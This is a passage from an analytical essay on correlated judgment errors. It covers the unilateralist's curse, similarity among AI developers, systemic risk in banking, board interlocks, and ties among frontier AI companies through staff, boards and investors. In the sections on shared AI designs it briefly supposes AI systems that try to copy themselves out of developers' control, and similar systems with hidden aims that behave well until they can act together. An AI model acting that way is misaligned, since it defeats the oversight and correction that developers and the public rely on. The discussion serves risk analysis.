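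But if everyone reasons this way, all five stay silent whatever they think, and their silence carries no information. The solution is for scientists with favourable impressions to publish only some of the time. Suppose there are 15 scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and who consider a paper worth publishing if it is more likely good than bad. Those with favourable impressions should then publish about 15% of the time. If they all followed their impressions instead, somebody would publish a harmful paper 99% of the time, and a beneficial paper would almost never go unpublished. By the post's formulas, publishing less often lowers the first figure to 43% but leaves a beneficial paper unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time for either kind of paper.

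Only evidence can show how far real people reason like this. The post cites a study of federal auctions in which firms largely avoided the related "winner's curse", where the highest bidder overestimates the value and so pays too much. But the reasoning also depends on people forming their impressions independently. If the other AI leaders hold back because they all read the same alarming report, their restraint provides little more evidence than one person's opinion.

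A different objection is that the world already has too much conformity. Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, points to people who did good by defying those around them, such as Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who championed handwashing. Hornbein argues that loyalty, punishment and lost promotions already discourage dissent, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues admit it is "embarrassing" that their principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They also accept that removing the curse could make things worse where other pressures already hold people back too much. But they suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones.

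A commenter on Hornbein's essay raises a problem specific to similar groups. If 90% of people take their opinion from one guru, the majority view is really one person's view, while the dissenting 10% may have reached theirs independently. If the dissenters then conformed, the group would lose the better evidence. The commenter advises, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought".

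Institutions can also make the curse harmless. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes a researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug but warns of side effects. The researcher should probably pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch such dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three. On that view, the history of useful mavericks is weak evidence about AI, because society usually had time to correct the harmful ones.

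### Is it lucky that AI companies build in much the same way?

One argument in AI safety applies the one-mistake-is-enough rule to the technology itself. The leading companies use the same basic design of neural network, train it on much the same text from the internet, begin by teaching it to predict the next piece of text, and sell the result as a chatbot. If each company used a different approach instead, disaster would be more likely, because any one of the approaches could kill everyone. If each approach had an independent 10% chance of doing so, five companies sharing one approach would create a 10% risk, while five using different approaches would create a 41% risk. Similarity also helps safety researchers, who need to understand only one kind of system.

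The arithmetic is correct, but it is based on every approach being equally dangerous. Variety lowers this kind of risk only when it replaces a more dangerous approach. For example, if the shared approach had a 50% chance of being deadly, five separate approaches at 10% each would be safer. But every company would have to give up the dangerous approach. If one kept it while the other four switched, the risk would rise to 67%.

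The argument also holds only if systems built alike are similarly dangerous. Companies can start from the same design and then diverge in the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, which may matter more for alignment than the design does. Secrecy makes this divergence more likely, because companies cannot copy methods they don't know about. Even identical models can carry different risks if only one company guards its model against theft. Companies with similar technology can therefore make different decisions, and the most reckless company can still set the level of risk.

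The most disputed assumption is that one bad system is enough to cause disaster. Those who accept it think attack is easier than defence, so a safe AI released a few months before a dangerous one would offer little protection. Others think one responsible company could prevent disaster by helping the others, whether by finding a reliable method of alignment, showing that standard training produces dangerous systems, or proving that careful development can be profitable. Disaster would then require every company to fail, and variety would be valuable. But rivals would have to adopt what the responsible company learned, and that company has commercial reasons to keep its methods secret.

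This dispute bears on proposals to merge AI development in Western countries, which Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines. A single project is the extreme case of similarity. It would prevent a second Western company from making a separate fatal mistake, but it would also leave no other Western company to notice its mistakes or offer an alternative.

### Learning from a first failure

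A flawed system may also cause a small accident before it causes a large one. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ as a model of the risk from n AI systems acting separately, partly because developers may see failed attempts and respond. If they caught one system competently trying to copy itself out of their control, they would probably watch similar systems more closely. The risk then depends on the chance that an attempt succeeds before developers catch any attempt.

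The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose five companies each release one system, one after another, and each system has a 30% chance of being flawed. A flawed system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise causes a smaller accident that reveals the flaw. The overall risk of catastrophe depends on what the remaining companies do after an accident:

| | They learn nothing | They fix that flaw if they have it | They find and fix any flaw they have |
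|---|---|---|---|
| All five share one design | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Five separate designs | 14% | 14% | 8% |

Sharing a design barely reduces the risk of disaster if nobody learns from accidents, because a shared flaw then gives five chances of catastrophe. It helps much more if companies do learn, because after an accident at one company, the others know exactly what to fix. But this works only if the accident comes early, people recognise what caused it, and the flaw is fixable.

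Those conditions may fail together. If the companies release their systems at about the same time, nobody can learn from the first accident before the others are exposed. Some alignment researchers also worry that similar AI systems with similar hidden aims could all behave well until they were able to act together, leaving no small accident to learn from. Others reply that less capable systems would probably act too early and get caught, or that researchers could expose the problem in experiments. If nobody can fix the shared flaw, the companies will need a different design, which is easier to find if somebody has already been working on one.

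### Why safer banks can make a riskier system

Banking shows how each organisation can reduce its own risk while making joint failure more likely. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) examines banks that spread their money over several assets. Spreading makes each bank less likely to fail, but if many banks spread their money in the same way, the chance of multiple failures can rise.

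An example with two banks and two assets shows the effect. Suppose each asset is equally likely to lose any share of its value, from nothing to all of it, and the two losses are independent. A bank fails if it loses more than 90% of its money. If each bank holds a different asset, each fails 10% of the time and both fail 1% of the time. If each bank puts half its money in each asset, each fails only 2% of the time, but they always fail together. Splitting the money makes each bank one-fifth as likely to fail but makes a double failure twice as likely.

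Spreading the money is still better in this example unless a double failure is more than 18 times as costly as a single one. It could be, because economic disruption tends to grow disproportionately as more banks fail at once, as Beale and colleagues note. Customers of one failed bank can turn to another, but not if every bank has failed. In their models, the banks' overall exposure to risk and the diversity of their holdings largely explained the expected cost to the system. Regulators could therefore encourage banks to diversify in different ways. An individual bank has little reason to do so on its own. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* explains that a bank ignores the risk to others when it becomes more like them.

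AI companies face a similar choice when deciding whether to all use the best safety tests known. Using them makes each company less likely to release a dangerous model, but a danger that gets past the tests at one company will probably get past them at the rest. If a single dangerous release would be catastrophic, the common tests are still worth having, just as spreading the money would be if one bank's failure could ruin the economy. If the world could contain one bad release but not five at once, it would be safer for some companies to use different tests, even slightly worse ones.

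## Do shared boards and elite networks make organisations decide alike?

Companies that share directors tend to adopt the same practices, probably in part because directors take what they learn on one board to another. Sociologists have studied such ties for more than a century, mostly among large American corporations. They have learned a good deal about when companies copy one another, but have seldom examined whether the companies were mistaken.

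### From the power elite to the inner circle

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small set of people at the top of American business, government and the military held the country's commanding positions. *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* (Chu and Davis, 2016) quotes his remark that the boards of major corporations showed "a heavy overlapping" among these elites. Mills did not think their members needed to plot, and the paper's 2011 draft quotes his view that there was "nothing conspiratorial about it".

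Two companies have a *board interlock* when one person sits on both boards. A few busy directors create a disproportionate share of these ties, because someone who sits on k boards links k(k − 1)/2 pairs of companies. A director with two seats creates one tie, while a director with nine, as Vernon Jordan had for much of the 1980s and 1990s, creates 36.

Michael Useem called such directors the "inner circle" in *The Inner Circle* (1984), a study of American and British boards. They tended to care about business as a whole and not just their own industry, and they were more likely than other directors to join policy organisations or serve in government. According to Chu and Davis, a newcomer to his first board, almost always a man, might impress a member of the inner circle, who would recommend him to other boards and nudge him towards suitable political views. If members thought alike, it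 was partly because they chose people who would fit in and partly because they influenced one another's views.

Early researchers often assumed that a well-connected elite mattered. By the late 1980s, sociologists had begun to measure what the connections did. *What Do Interlocks Do?* (Mizruchi, 1996) reviews the causes and consequences of interlocks and the growing criticism of the research. Researchers have credited interlocks with training new members of the elite, bringing executives' politics closer together and spreading business practices. The spread of practices is the easiest of these effects to study, because researchers can often find out when each company adopted a practice and who its directors were at the time.

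### Practices that spread from board to board

A *poison pill* is a contract that punishes a hostile bidder, typically by letting the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set limit. Many large American companies adopted one in the later 1980s. Gerald Davis (1991) found that the best predictor of adoption among Fortune 500 companies was the number of ties a company had, through shared directors, to earlier adopters. Companies with one tie adopted at a rate about 60% higher than companies with none. With three ties the rate was more than double, and it peaked at about 2.5 times with six.

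Other practices spread in different ways. Davis and Henrich Greve (1997) compared the pill with the *golden parachute*, a generous severance deal for executives who lose their jobs after a takeover. Pills spread quickly through shared directors, while parachutes spread slowly among companies in the same area.

*Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild, 1993) found that managers also copied acquisitions they had seen while sitting on other companies' boards, even though buying a company is a major commitment and adopting a poison pill costs little. The study used data from 1981 to 1990 on a sample of 327 firms.

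In *When Do Interlocks Matter?*, Haunschild and Christine Beckman later tested whether board ties influence acquisitions less when managers can get information elsewhere. Two of the three other sources they tested weakened the influence of board ties, and the third strengthened it. One that weakened it was the chief executive's membership of the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large companies. If the same holds for AI companies, a shared director might matter most for what the companies keep secret, such as unpublished test results, because anyone can read and copy a published safety policy.

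Haunschild and Beckman also found that information from similar companies had more influence than information from dissimilar ones. Similarity and contact may therefore reinforce each other.

Boards may even pass on a habit of copying. *Second-Order Imitation* combined company records with surveys of large American firms. It found that when a company had set one policy by imitating others, its board ties could prompt other firms to imitate too, both on that policy and on a different one. Such a habit would make companies' decisions less independent even on questions their shared directors had never discussed.

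### The spread of backdated stock options

Backdating stock options is the practice closest to a shared mistake. An option lets an employee buy shares at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. A company that backdates an option pretends to have granted it on an earlier day, when the price was lower, so the employee starts with a hidden gain. Backdating can be legal if the board approves it and the company reports it properly, but most of the companies in the scandal of the 2000s allegedly failed at least one of these requirements.

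Companies that backdated stock options did not disclose it, so Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby (2009), in *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks*, thought it unlikely that each had invented the practice independently. They found that a company was more likely to start backdating if one of its directors sat on the board of a company that had already done so. The increase was about one-third of the overall chance of starting, so if that chance were 10%, a shared director would add about three percentage points.

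Companies were also more likely to start if their directors received options at the same time, or if the chief executive was younger or held more of the company's stock and options. Sharing an auditor or location with other companies also helped to explain the spread. But Bizjak and colleagues found little evidence that board independence made a difference. In corporate governance, an independent director has no close ties to the company's management. Such a director can still share the assumptions of every other director in the industry, so the judgments of an independent board may not be statistically independent of those of other boards.

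Companies could also learn about backdating from their lawyers. Dechow, in *How Do Accounting Practices Spread?*, found that the odds of backdating were 53% to 88% higher for a company whose law firm had another client that backdated, after accounting for board ties and location. That would raise a 10% chance of backdating to roughly 15% to 17%. Dechow hypothesises that executives stopped seeing the practice as improper when they learned from their lawyers that other companies did it. If so, executives who may never have met made the same mistake about what was acceptable.

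Lawyers also played a large part in the history of the poison pill. Anderson (2026) traced the wording of 3,500 pills back to the early 1980s and found that several law firms had developed the device over about a decade, largely by adapting existing documents. Some companies that seem to have copied one another's pills may therefore have been following similar legal advice.

### Influence, likeness or the same circumstances?

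Shared lawyers are one example of a wider problem, which is that linked companies can act alike for several reasons. One may have influenced the other. But people also tend to form ties with those who resemble them (*homophily*), so like-minded directors might have made the same choice without ever meeting. Or the companies may face the same circumstances, such as a wave of takeovers in their industry.

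A researcher could easily mistake shared circumstances for influence. Suppose half of all companies face a takeover threat. Threatened companies adopt a poison pill 60% of the time, the rest adopt one 20% of the time, and no company pays attention to what others do. Each company shares a director with one other, and 80% of these ties join two threatened companies or two unthreatened ones. A company tied to an adopter will then adopt 46% of the time, compared with 36% for a company tied to a non-adopter. A tie to an adopter seems to make adoption 28% more likely, but the difference arises only because companies tend to be tied to others in the same situation.

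That is not much smaller than the effect Bizjak and colleagues found for backdating. A researcher could remove the false effect by comparing threatened companies only with each other, but would need to know which companies were threatened.

The order in which companies adopt a practice gives some evidence of whether they influenced each other. Studies by Davis and by Bizjak and colleagues looked at whether companies followed earlier adopters, as one would expect if practices spread by influence. But a common threat can also reach some companies before others. Statistical controls for industry, location or auditors also help, but they remove only the differences that researchers measured.

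Comparing two practices is more informative. Companies adopted both poison pills and golden parachutes in response to the takeovers of the 1980s. If companies with shared directors made the same choices only because the companies were alike, one might expect both practices to follow the same ties. Davis and Greve found that they did not, which suggests that directors spread the pill between boards. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a similarity between two companies could affect whether they adopted pills more than whether they adopted parachutes.

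The most convincing studies would use an event that directly affects one company and can affect another only through the tie between them. Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry used a strategy of this kind in *The Consequences to Directors of Deploying Poison Pills* to study how adopting a pill affects directors' careers. They needed something that made a director more likely to adopt a pill but was unrelated to that director's own company. They used two measures: how many of the director's colleagues sat on the boards of pill-adopting companies in other industries, and the director's exposure, through those colleagues, to legal developments.

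Looking only at other industries rules out threats specific to the company's own industry, but directors may still choose colleagues who think like them. Legal developments help more with that problem, because similarity between two directors does not cause court rulings or legislation. However, Johnson and colleagues drew on earlier evidence that boards influence one another, and they mainly studied what happened to directors afterwards.

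Random assignment would provide even clearer evidence. If a business school assigned students to classes by lottery and former classmates later ran their companies alike, homophily could not explain the similarity, because the students hadn't chosen one another, though a shared teacher still might. Researchers could also study pairs of companies whose shared director died unexpectedly. If the director had been carrying ideas between the two boards, the companies' later decisions should become less alike. Any similarity caused by common circumstances should remain.

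### How the American network came apart

Since 2000, American companies have lost many of their board ties. Chu and Davis followed more than 27,000 directors of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1997 to 2010. The inner circle had almost disappeared by the end:

| | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors on six or more boards | 17 | 0 |
| Directors on five boards | 44 | 11 |
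| Average number of ties per company | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| Average steps between two S&P 500 companies | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| S&P 500 boards within three steps of the best-connected company | 84% | 61% |

The main reason was that companies stopped favouring well-connected directors. In 1997, a director with three or more seats was 2.2 times as likely as a director with one seat to gain another within a year. By 2009, the ratio had fallen to 0.66. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, investors and analysts began to see people with many seats as overstretched, and some companies limited how many seats a director could hold. When Chu and Davis simulated director hiring with the older preferences unchanged, the network in 2010 was about as close-knit as it had been in 1996.

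If shared directors spread practices, a looser network should spread them less. Chu and Davis simulated five years of adoption of the poison pill, a takeover defence, on the 1982 network and the looser 2010 network, using Davis's estimates of how much each tie mattered. The share of companies adopting a pill was 62% on the 1982 network and 50% on the 2010 one. Halfway through, two-thirds of the companies adopting on the older network had ties to at least three earlier adopters, compared with a quarter on the newer one. The looser network made rapid copying through several shared directors much rarer, but half the companies still adopted the same defence.

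Ties may also have made executives less extreme. Val Burris (2005) studied executives' 1980 political donations. The share going to Republicans differed by an average of 24 percentage points between two executives on the same board, compared with 34 points between any two executives. Serving on the same board was associated with much more similar giving than working in the same industry or state.

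Chu and Davis suggest that dense ties once encouraged moderate politics and that losing them left executives more polarised. In another simulation, they gave each executive an initial, usually strong, leaning towards one party, then moved it slightly towards the average of that person's board colleagues. Executives who shared a board ended up an average of 24 points apart on the 1997 network and 30 points apart on the 2010 network, where very few still gave similar amounts to both parties. But Chu and Davis assumed that colleagues influence one another and adjusted the model to resemble Burris's results. The simulation therefore shows how much moderation such influence could produce, but not whether influence was the cause.

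If dense ties did moderate executives' views, the effect may have been mixed, as it is with deliberation. The ties would have made executives' judgments more alike, but may also have moved those who began at opposite extremes closer to the truth.

Mizruchi explains the moderation differently. In a draft essay, *Power without Efficacy* (2007), he argues that American business leaders after the Second World War accepted unions, regulation and some social spending because an active state, a strong labour movement and the large banks constrained them. Those constraints weakened from the 1970s onwards, and a wave of takeovers in the 1980s made executives concentrate on their own companies' short-term performance. On this account, executives had taken similar positions largely because they faced the same pressures, and only partly because they were in contact with one another.

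Ties between companies also helped them defend one another. According to Work in Progress' *Can corporate leaders work together to rebuff activists?* (2017), well-connected companies could once rely on their networks to resist activist shareholders, but lost this protection as the network fractured. Companies can cooperate this way without agreeing about much else, since each has an interest in keeping activists out.

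### Domhoff's objection

Tom Mills and G. William Domhoff argue in *The policy-planning capacity of the American corporate community* (2023) that corporate leaders reach agreement outside company boards, in foundations, think tanks and policy-discussion groups. They examined the directors of the 250 largest American corporations and of six such organisations in 1935–36 and again in 2010–11. Shared directors closely connected the six organisations to the corporations in both periods, and the organisations did more to hold the network together in the later one. Mills and Domhoff therefore doubt that American business lost its ability to agree on policy when banks lost their central place in the network.

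An analysis of 292 foreign-policy and trade issues between 1982 and 2002 found that the US government enacted the preferences of the Council on Foreign Relations, a policy-discussion group with many corporate members, in 70.5% of cases. It found that the preferences of the general public and of 24 interest groups had no measurable effect.

These findings show that business leaders had places to reach agreement and that one such group often got what it wanted. They don't show that the meetings changed anyone's mind, because a policy group can also attract people who already agree. But Haunschild and Beckman's finding about the Business Roundtable fits Domhoff's view, since membership partly replaced board ties as a source of information. Even if AI companies share few directors, their leaders could influence one another through such groups.

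### Shared practices and shared errors

To show that ties make errors more alike, researchers need to know who was wrong. That is hard to say about poison pills, because economists disagree about whether they do harm. *The Insignificance of Clear Day Poison Pills* (Catan, 2017) explains that a board can adopt a pill at very short notice without asking shareholders. A company without a pill can therefore defend itself almost as well as a company with one, so the many boards that copied others in adopting a pill before any bidder appeared may have made little difference by doing so.

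In the University of Michigan's *America's corporate boards are separated by just four handshakes*, Davis says that close ties between boards can spread rumours, but also reforms that benefit shareholders.

Backdating options was usually improper, but the executives who did it may have knowingly broken the rules for money rather than misjudged anything. Many of them profited, and companies were more likely to start backdating when their directors received options too. If the executives did make a mistake, it might have been thinking that the practice was acceptable or that nobody would find out.

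Suppose one nevertheless counts every decision to start backdating as an error. With the 10% chance used earlier, a company tied to a backdater would make the error about 13.3% of the time. The correlation between two tied companies' errors would then be

(0.133 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.04.

Five companies with that correlation between every pair would be equivalent to about 4.4 independent judges, so a one-third increase in the chance of an uncommon mistake reduces a group's independence only slightly. However, the calculation covers only board ties. Shared lawyers, auditors and incentives could make the total correlation considerably higher.

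A direct test would use questions with known answers, as the Delft studies of technical experts did. Researchers could ask executives and directors to estimate, for example, how likely various products were to fail, then check whether people who shared a board erred in the same direction more often than people who did not. The diffusion studies have no known answers to check against, so they can measure how similar companies' decisions are but not how correlated their leaders' errors are.

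## How closely are frontier AI companies tied to one another?

Frontier AI companies are connected mainly through shared investors and people who have worked at more than one of the companies, and much less through shared directors, which sociologists studied in older industries. OpenAI and Anthropic have no directors in common, but Anthropic's founders used to work at OpenAI, and at least 95 investors have put money into both companies. Such ties could make leaders' mistakes more alike, although some of these ties exist because former colleagues fell out over risk.

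### Where the leaders used to work

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) maps a network of about 60 named people in leading roles and about 40 organisations. OpenAI is at the centre because more people have joined or left it than any other organisation in the network. OpenAI recruited many researchers from Google Brain, a research group that later became part of Google DeepMind. Fletcher and Khan say that from 2013 to 2022, Google Brain was the main incubator of the people who built the frontier models.

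Several of the people they follow have worked at three of these companies or returned to one they had left. The years show when each person joined:

| Person | Career |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain (2015), OpenAI (2016), Anthropic (2021) |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain (2015), OpenAI (2018), Anthropic (2021) |
| John Schulman | OpenAI (2015), Anthropic (2024), Thinking Machines Lab (2025) |
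| Barret Zoph | Google Brain, OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab (2024), OpenAI (2026) |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind (2017), OpenAI (2020), DeepMind (2022), xAI (2023) |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI (2021), xAI (2023), OpenAI (2024) |

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Zoph and two other researchers returned to OpenAI in January 2026, after about 15 months away.

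Less prominent staff have also moved between companies. Palazzolo and Muppidi, who charted OpenAI's management for the news site The Information in November 2025, report that many of OpenAI's technical staff came from Google, DeepMind, Nvidia or Meta.

Some companies have other origins. The three founders of Mistral, a French developer, came from Google DeepMind and Meta. Yann LeCun, who long doubted that scaling up today's designs would lead to general intelligence, left Meta in January 2026 to found AMI Labs. Fletcher and Khan trace the development of only five companies in detail, all of them American, so their account gives little information about how Chinese developers are connected to the rest.

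### From Google Brain to Anthropic

Dario Amodei spent less than a year at Google Brain before moving to OpenAI in July 2016, where he became vice president of research. Olah took the same route two years later. Around the end of 2020, both left OpenAI with Daniela Amodei, who led safety and policy, and several other senior people. They disagreed with OpenAI's approach to safety and founded Anthropic.

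The group took OpenAI's methods with them. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, had worked on *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how a model will improve as its developers increase its size, data and computing power. Fletcher and Khan point out that the same framework then guided development at both companies.

Using a shared method like this could lead both companies to make the same mistake. A scaling law predicts how well a model will guess the next piece of text, but does not directly predict when the model will gain a dangerous ability. If both companies read too much into such forecasts, the same new ability could surprise them at about the same time.

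But the founders had disagreed with the company they left. At Anthropic they developed Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. They also continued Olah's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Two companies with a common origin can develop different safety methods, and the split may have produced more variety than there would have been if everyone had stayed.

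Anthropic's founders still have a great deal of power. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, a company owned by seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, though a separate trust elects most of the board. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, a chart of the company's management, shows that all seven left OpenAI in 2020. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the filing leaves out Mann, who also came from OpenAI, though Anthropic said it was still fair to call him a co-founder.

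The founders' shared past at OpenAI matters less among Anthropic's wider staff. The company grew from roughly 300 employees in December 2023 to around 3,000 in May 2026, so about nine in ten joined at least three years after the split. Palazzolo notes that several departments include people from OpenAI, but most of the staff cannot have been present for the founders' formative arguments.

The influence of a common past should also fade. Suppose two companies start with the same working assumptions, and each independently discards 10% of its remaining original assumptions every year. After six years, each still holds 53% of the original assumptions, but they share only 28% of them. Hiring from one another can slow this divergence. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on aligning highly capable systems, joined Anthropic in 2024, and Schulman also joined briefly.

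### Is it a single culture?

Fletcher and Khan conclude that the industry's safety assumptions are those of "a single culturally homogenous group". Their data don't establish this, because the network records jobs, research collaborations and investments, not culture. Two people who worked at OpenAI for the same three years may have left with opposite views of it.

The way Fletcher and Khan chose people for the network is also a problem. They started from the most successful AI products and worked backwards to whatever had made them possible. This is a reasonable way to explain those products, but it favours people with links to the companies that made them. Suppose 60 of the 200 most senior people in AI had worked at OpenAI, and a researcher was three times as likely to include each of them as anyone else. Former OpenAI staff would then make up about 56% of the sample, but only 30% of the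 whole group. Their network also looks small partly because it includes only about 60 people.

Fletcher and Khan hypothesize that when people circulate among a few companies, the companies' habits converge, including how they test models and talk about safety. They later write that the network confirms that the industry is insular. That may be true, but a record of who moved where cannot show that habits converged afterwards. Testing that would require comparing the companies' practices before and after the moves.

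Their own account also describes a pattern of movement that could make the companies less alike. People focused on safety have tended to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or for new companies, while the more commercially minded have tended to stay or return. If people sort themselves like this, opinion inside each company becomes more uniform. That could be worse for a single company's decisions, because the people most likely to object to a release may already have gone to a competitor.

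OpenAI's first backers also don't fit easily into one culture. They included Reid Hoffman, a prominent donor to Democrats, as well as Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, who have both supported Donald Trump. That range is hard to reconcile with Fletcher and Khan's description of them as ideologically coherent. But they all had a background in Silicon Valley start-ups and were willing to fund an ambitious, uncertain project. These similarities may affect judgments about AI risk more than party politics does, but that claim needs its own evidence.

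### Who sits on the boards

In early October 2026, Anthropic had six directors and one empty seat, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*:

- Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, elected by holders of common shares
- Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, elected by investors with preferred shares
- Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, all chosen by the trust

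The seat was empty because Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, had resigned in May. According to loops, he presumably resigned over a conflict of interest.

None of the six is a director of OpenAI. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, chairs its board. In November 2025 the other members included Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who used to run the Gates Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced two more directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI belong to larger companies, whose directors also oversee businesses such as advertising or rockets.

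American law largely explains why OpenAI and Anthropic share no director. The Clayton Act of 1914 generally forbids one person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small companies and companies that compete over very little of their business. The ban applies without proof that the shared director did harm. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 as the companies came to compete more directly and regulators looked into the tie.

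Regulators have also taken an interest in weaker links between AI companies. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board who could attend meetings but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the two companies' partnership. The ban on competitors sharing directors doesn't stop a director's former colleagues from running a competitor, or an investor from owning shares in both companies. The lack of a shared director is also weak evidence that two companies are far apart, because the law would keep their leaders off each other's boards even if they agreed about everything.

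Indirect ties between the boards are easy to find. Vélez was once a partner at Sequoia Capital, which has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. He and Vince both once worked at Goldman Sachs, an underwriter of Anthropic's share offering. Anthropic notes that Hastings has served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft. These connections mostly show that large American companies recruit directors from a limited circle. Working at a bank long before frontier AI existed is unlikely to have taught a director how to judge a model's safety.

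Vince's membership of the Business Roundtable may be a more useful source of current information, since Haunschild and Beckman found that belonging to it partly substituted for board ties.

The closest link between OpenAI's overseers and Anthropic's founders is probably Paul Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation's new director, who also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and worked there with Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei for about three years. Christiano also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. That history may help him spot weaknesses an outsider would miss. It might also lead him to share some of the assumptions he is supposed to check, though the Foundation calls him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards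 are adequate.

Anthropic's trust recently chose Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist from outside this circle. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the appointment in October.

### Investors who back both sides

Venture capital firms used to avoid investing in direct competitors because they regarded it as a conflict of interest. In AI, many have abandoned that rule. The data company PitchBook counts at least 95 investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026; first published by The New York Times). That is about two-fifths of OpenAI's roughly 230 investors and a third of Anthropic's roughly 300. The shared investors include Sequoia, Founders Fund, Coatue and Altimeter.

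Some overlap would occur even if investors chose companies at random. If 1,000 investors were able to buy into either company, about 69 would end up in both by chance, on average, and if 5,000 were, about 14 would. The count therefore doesn't show that investors coordinate. It also includes some who bought shares indirectly from employees or earlier investors and may never have spoken to either company's management.

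An investor with access to two AI companies could carry information between them. Sound Ventures already had a stake in OpenAI when it wanted to invest in Anthropic in 2023, and it got permission from both Altman and Amodei. They presumably thought the money was worth the risk of leaks, or that the risk was small. Venture firms traditionally got access by buying a large stake in a young company and taking a board seat, as Accel did at Facebook with 11.4% of the shares. Few investors in AI companies can have that sort of access, because each company has hundreds of investors.

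Shared ownership can also change what an investor wants. Suppose that rushing out a model would add $10 billion to one company's value and take $8 billion from its rival's. An investor who owns 1% of the first company would gain $100 million, but one who owns 1% of both would gain only $20 million, and so has less reason to push for an early release. The investor in both would also lose more from an accident that damaged confidence in the whole industry. But both holdings are bets that AI will be very profitable. If it isn't, owning shares in a rival provides little protection, and the investor may be slow to accept bad news about the technology from either company.

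The largest technology companies have a more direct influence because they supply computing power as well as money. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google owns part of Anthropic, which competes with Google's own DeepMind. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes these stakes as hedges on the companies' own AI work and notes that none gives control. According to Anthropic's prospectus, many of these partners hold a class of shares that normally carries no votes. Their leverage comes instead from contracts, since a company that rents its computers from an investor has good reason to keep that investor happy.

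Leaders may also personally invest in one another's companies. Demis Hassabis's reported early stake in Anthropic would give him a financial interest in a competitor of Google DeepMind. But the investment may reflect an existing relationship more than it created one. According to a Financial Times report cited by Semafor, Amodei considers Hassabis a role model. Such admiration, which wouldn't appear in investment records, could align two people's judgments more than a shareholding could.

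### A map of almost 10,000 organisations

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, have tried to chart the industry's ties on a much larger scale. They began with 36 model developers and searched the web for news about each, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model to extract relationships, such as who supplies, funds, owns or competes with whom, from more than 13,000 documents. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 without those that appear only once or twice.

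Many ties on the map have a direction. Chips, for example, flow from a manufacturer to a cloud company and then to a model developer. Some chains form a loop, as when one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. These loops can inflate the companies' apparent value. They could also mislead anyone who treats each investment as an independent sign of confidence, because the same money and optimism may be behind all of them.

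The map has a similar weakness to Fletcher and Khan's. The search started from large model developers, so they are likely to look central, and Cen and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is densest around them. Public documents also omit private deals. Because the map covers organisations rather than individuals, it is better at showing where a shortage or failure might spread than whose opinions influence whom.

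Still, companies that share a supplier can make the same mistakes even if they have no contact with each other. Scale AI, which prepares training data, worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the same time. If its workers had systematically misjudged which answers were harmful, all three companies' models could have learned the same mistakes. Fletcher and Khan make a related point about Nvidia, whose chips affect which designs are practical to build, but they overstate it by calling Nvidia a sole supplier, because Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon.

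### Former colleagues as rivals

Ties between rival companies can break quickly once they start to give one side an advantage, as happened with Scale AI. In June 2025 its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work, and Meta took a large stake in Scale. Scale's other big customers then began cutting ties with the company, which was now partly owned by a competitor.

Some people who once worked closely together have since split. Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman, left its board in 2018 after disputes over control and direction, and started xAI in 2023. Semafor called his failed lawsuit against OpenAI a "family squabble". That fairly describes how the two men know each other, but their shared history doesn't rule out real differences.

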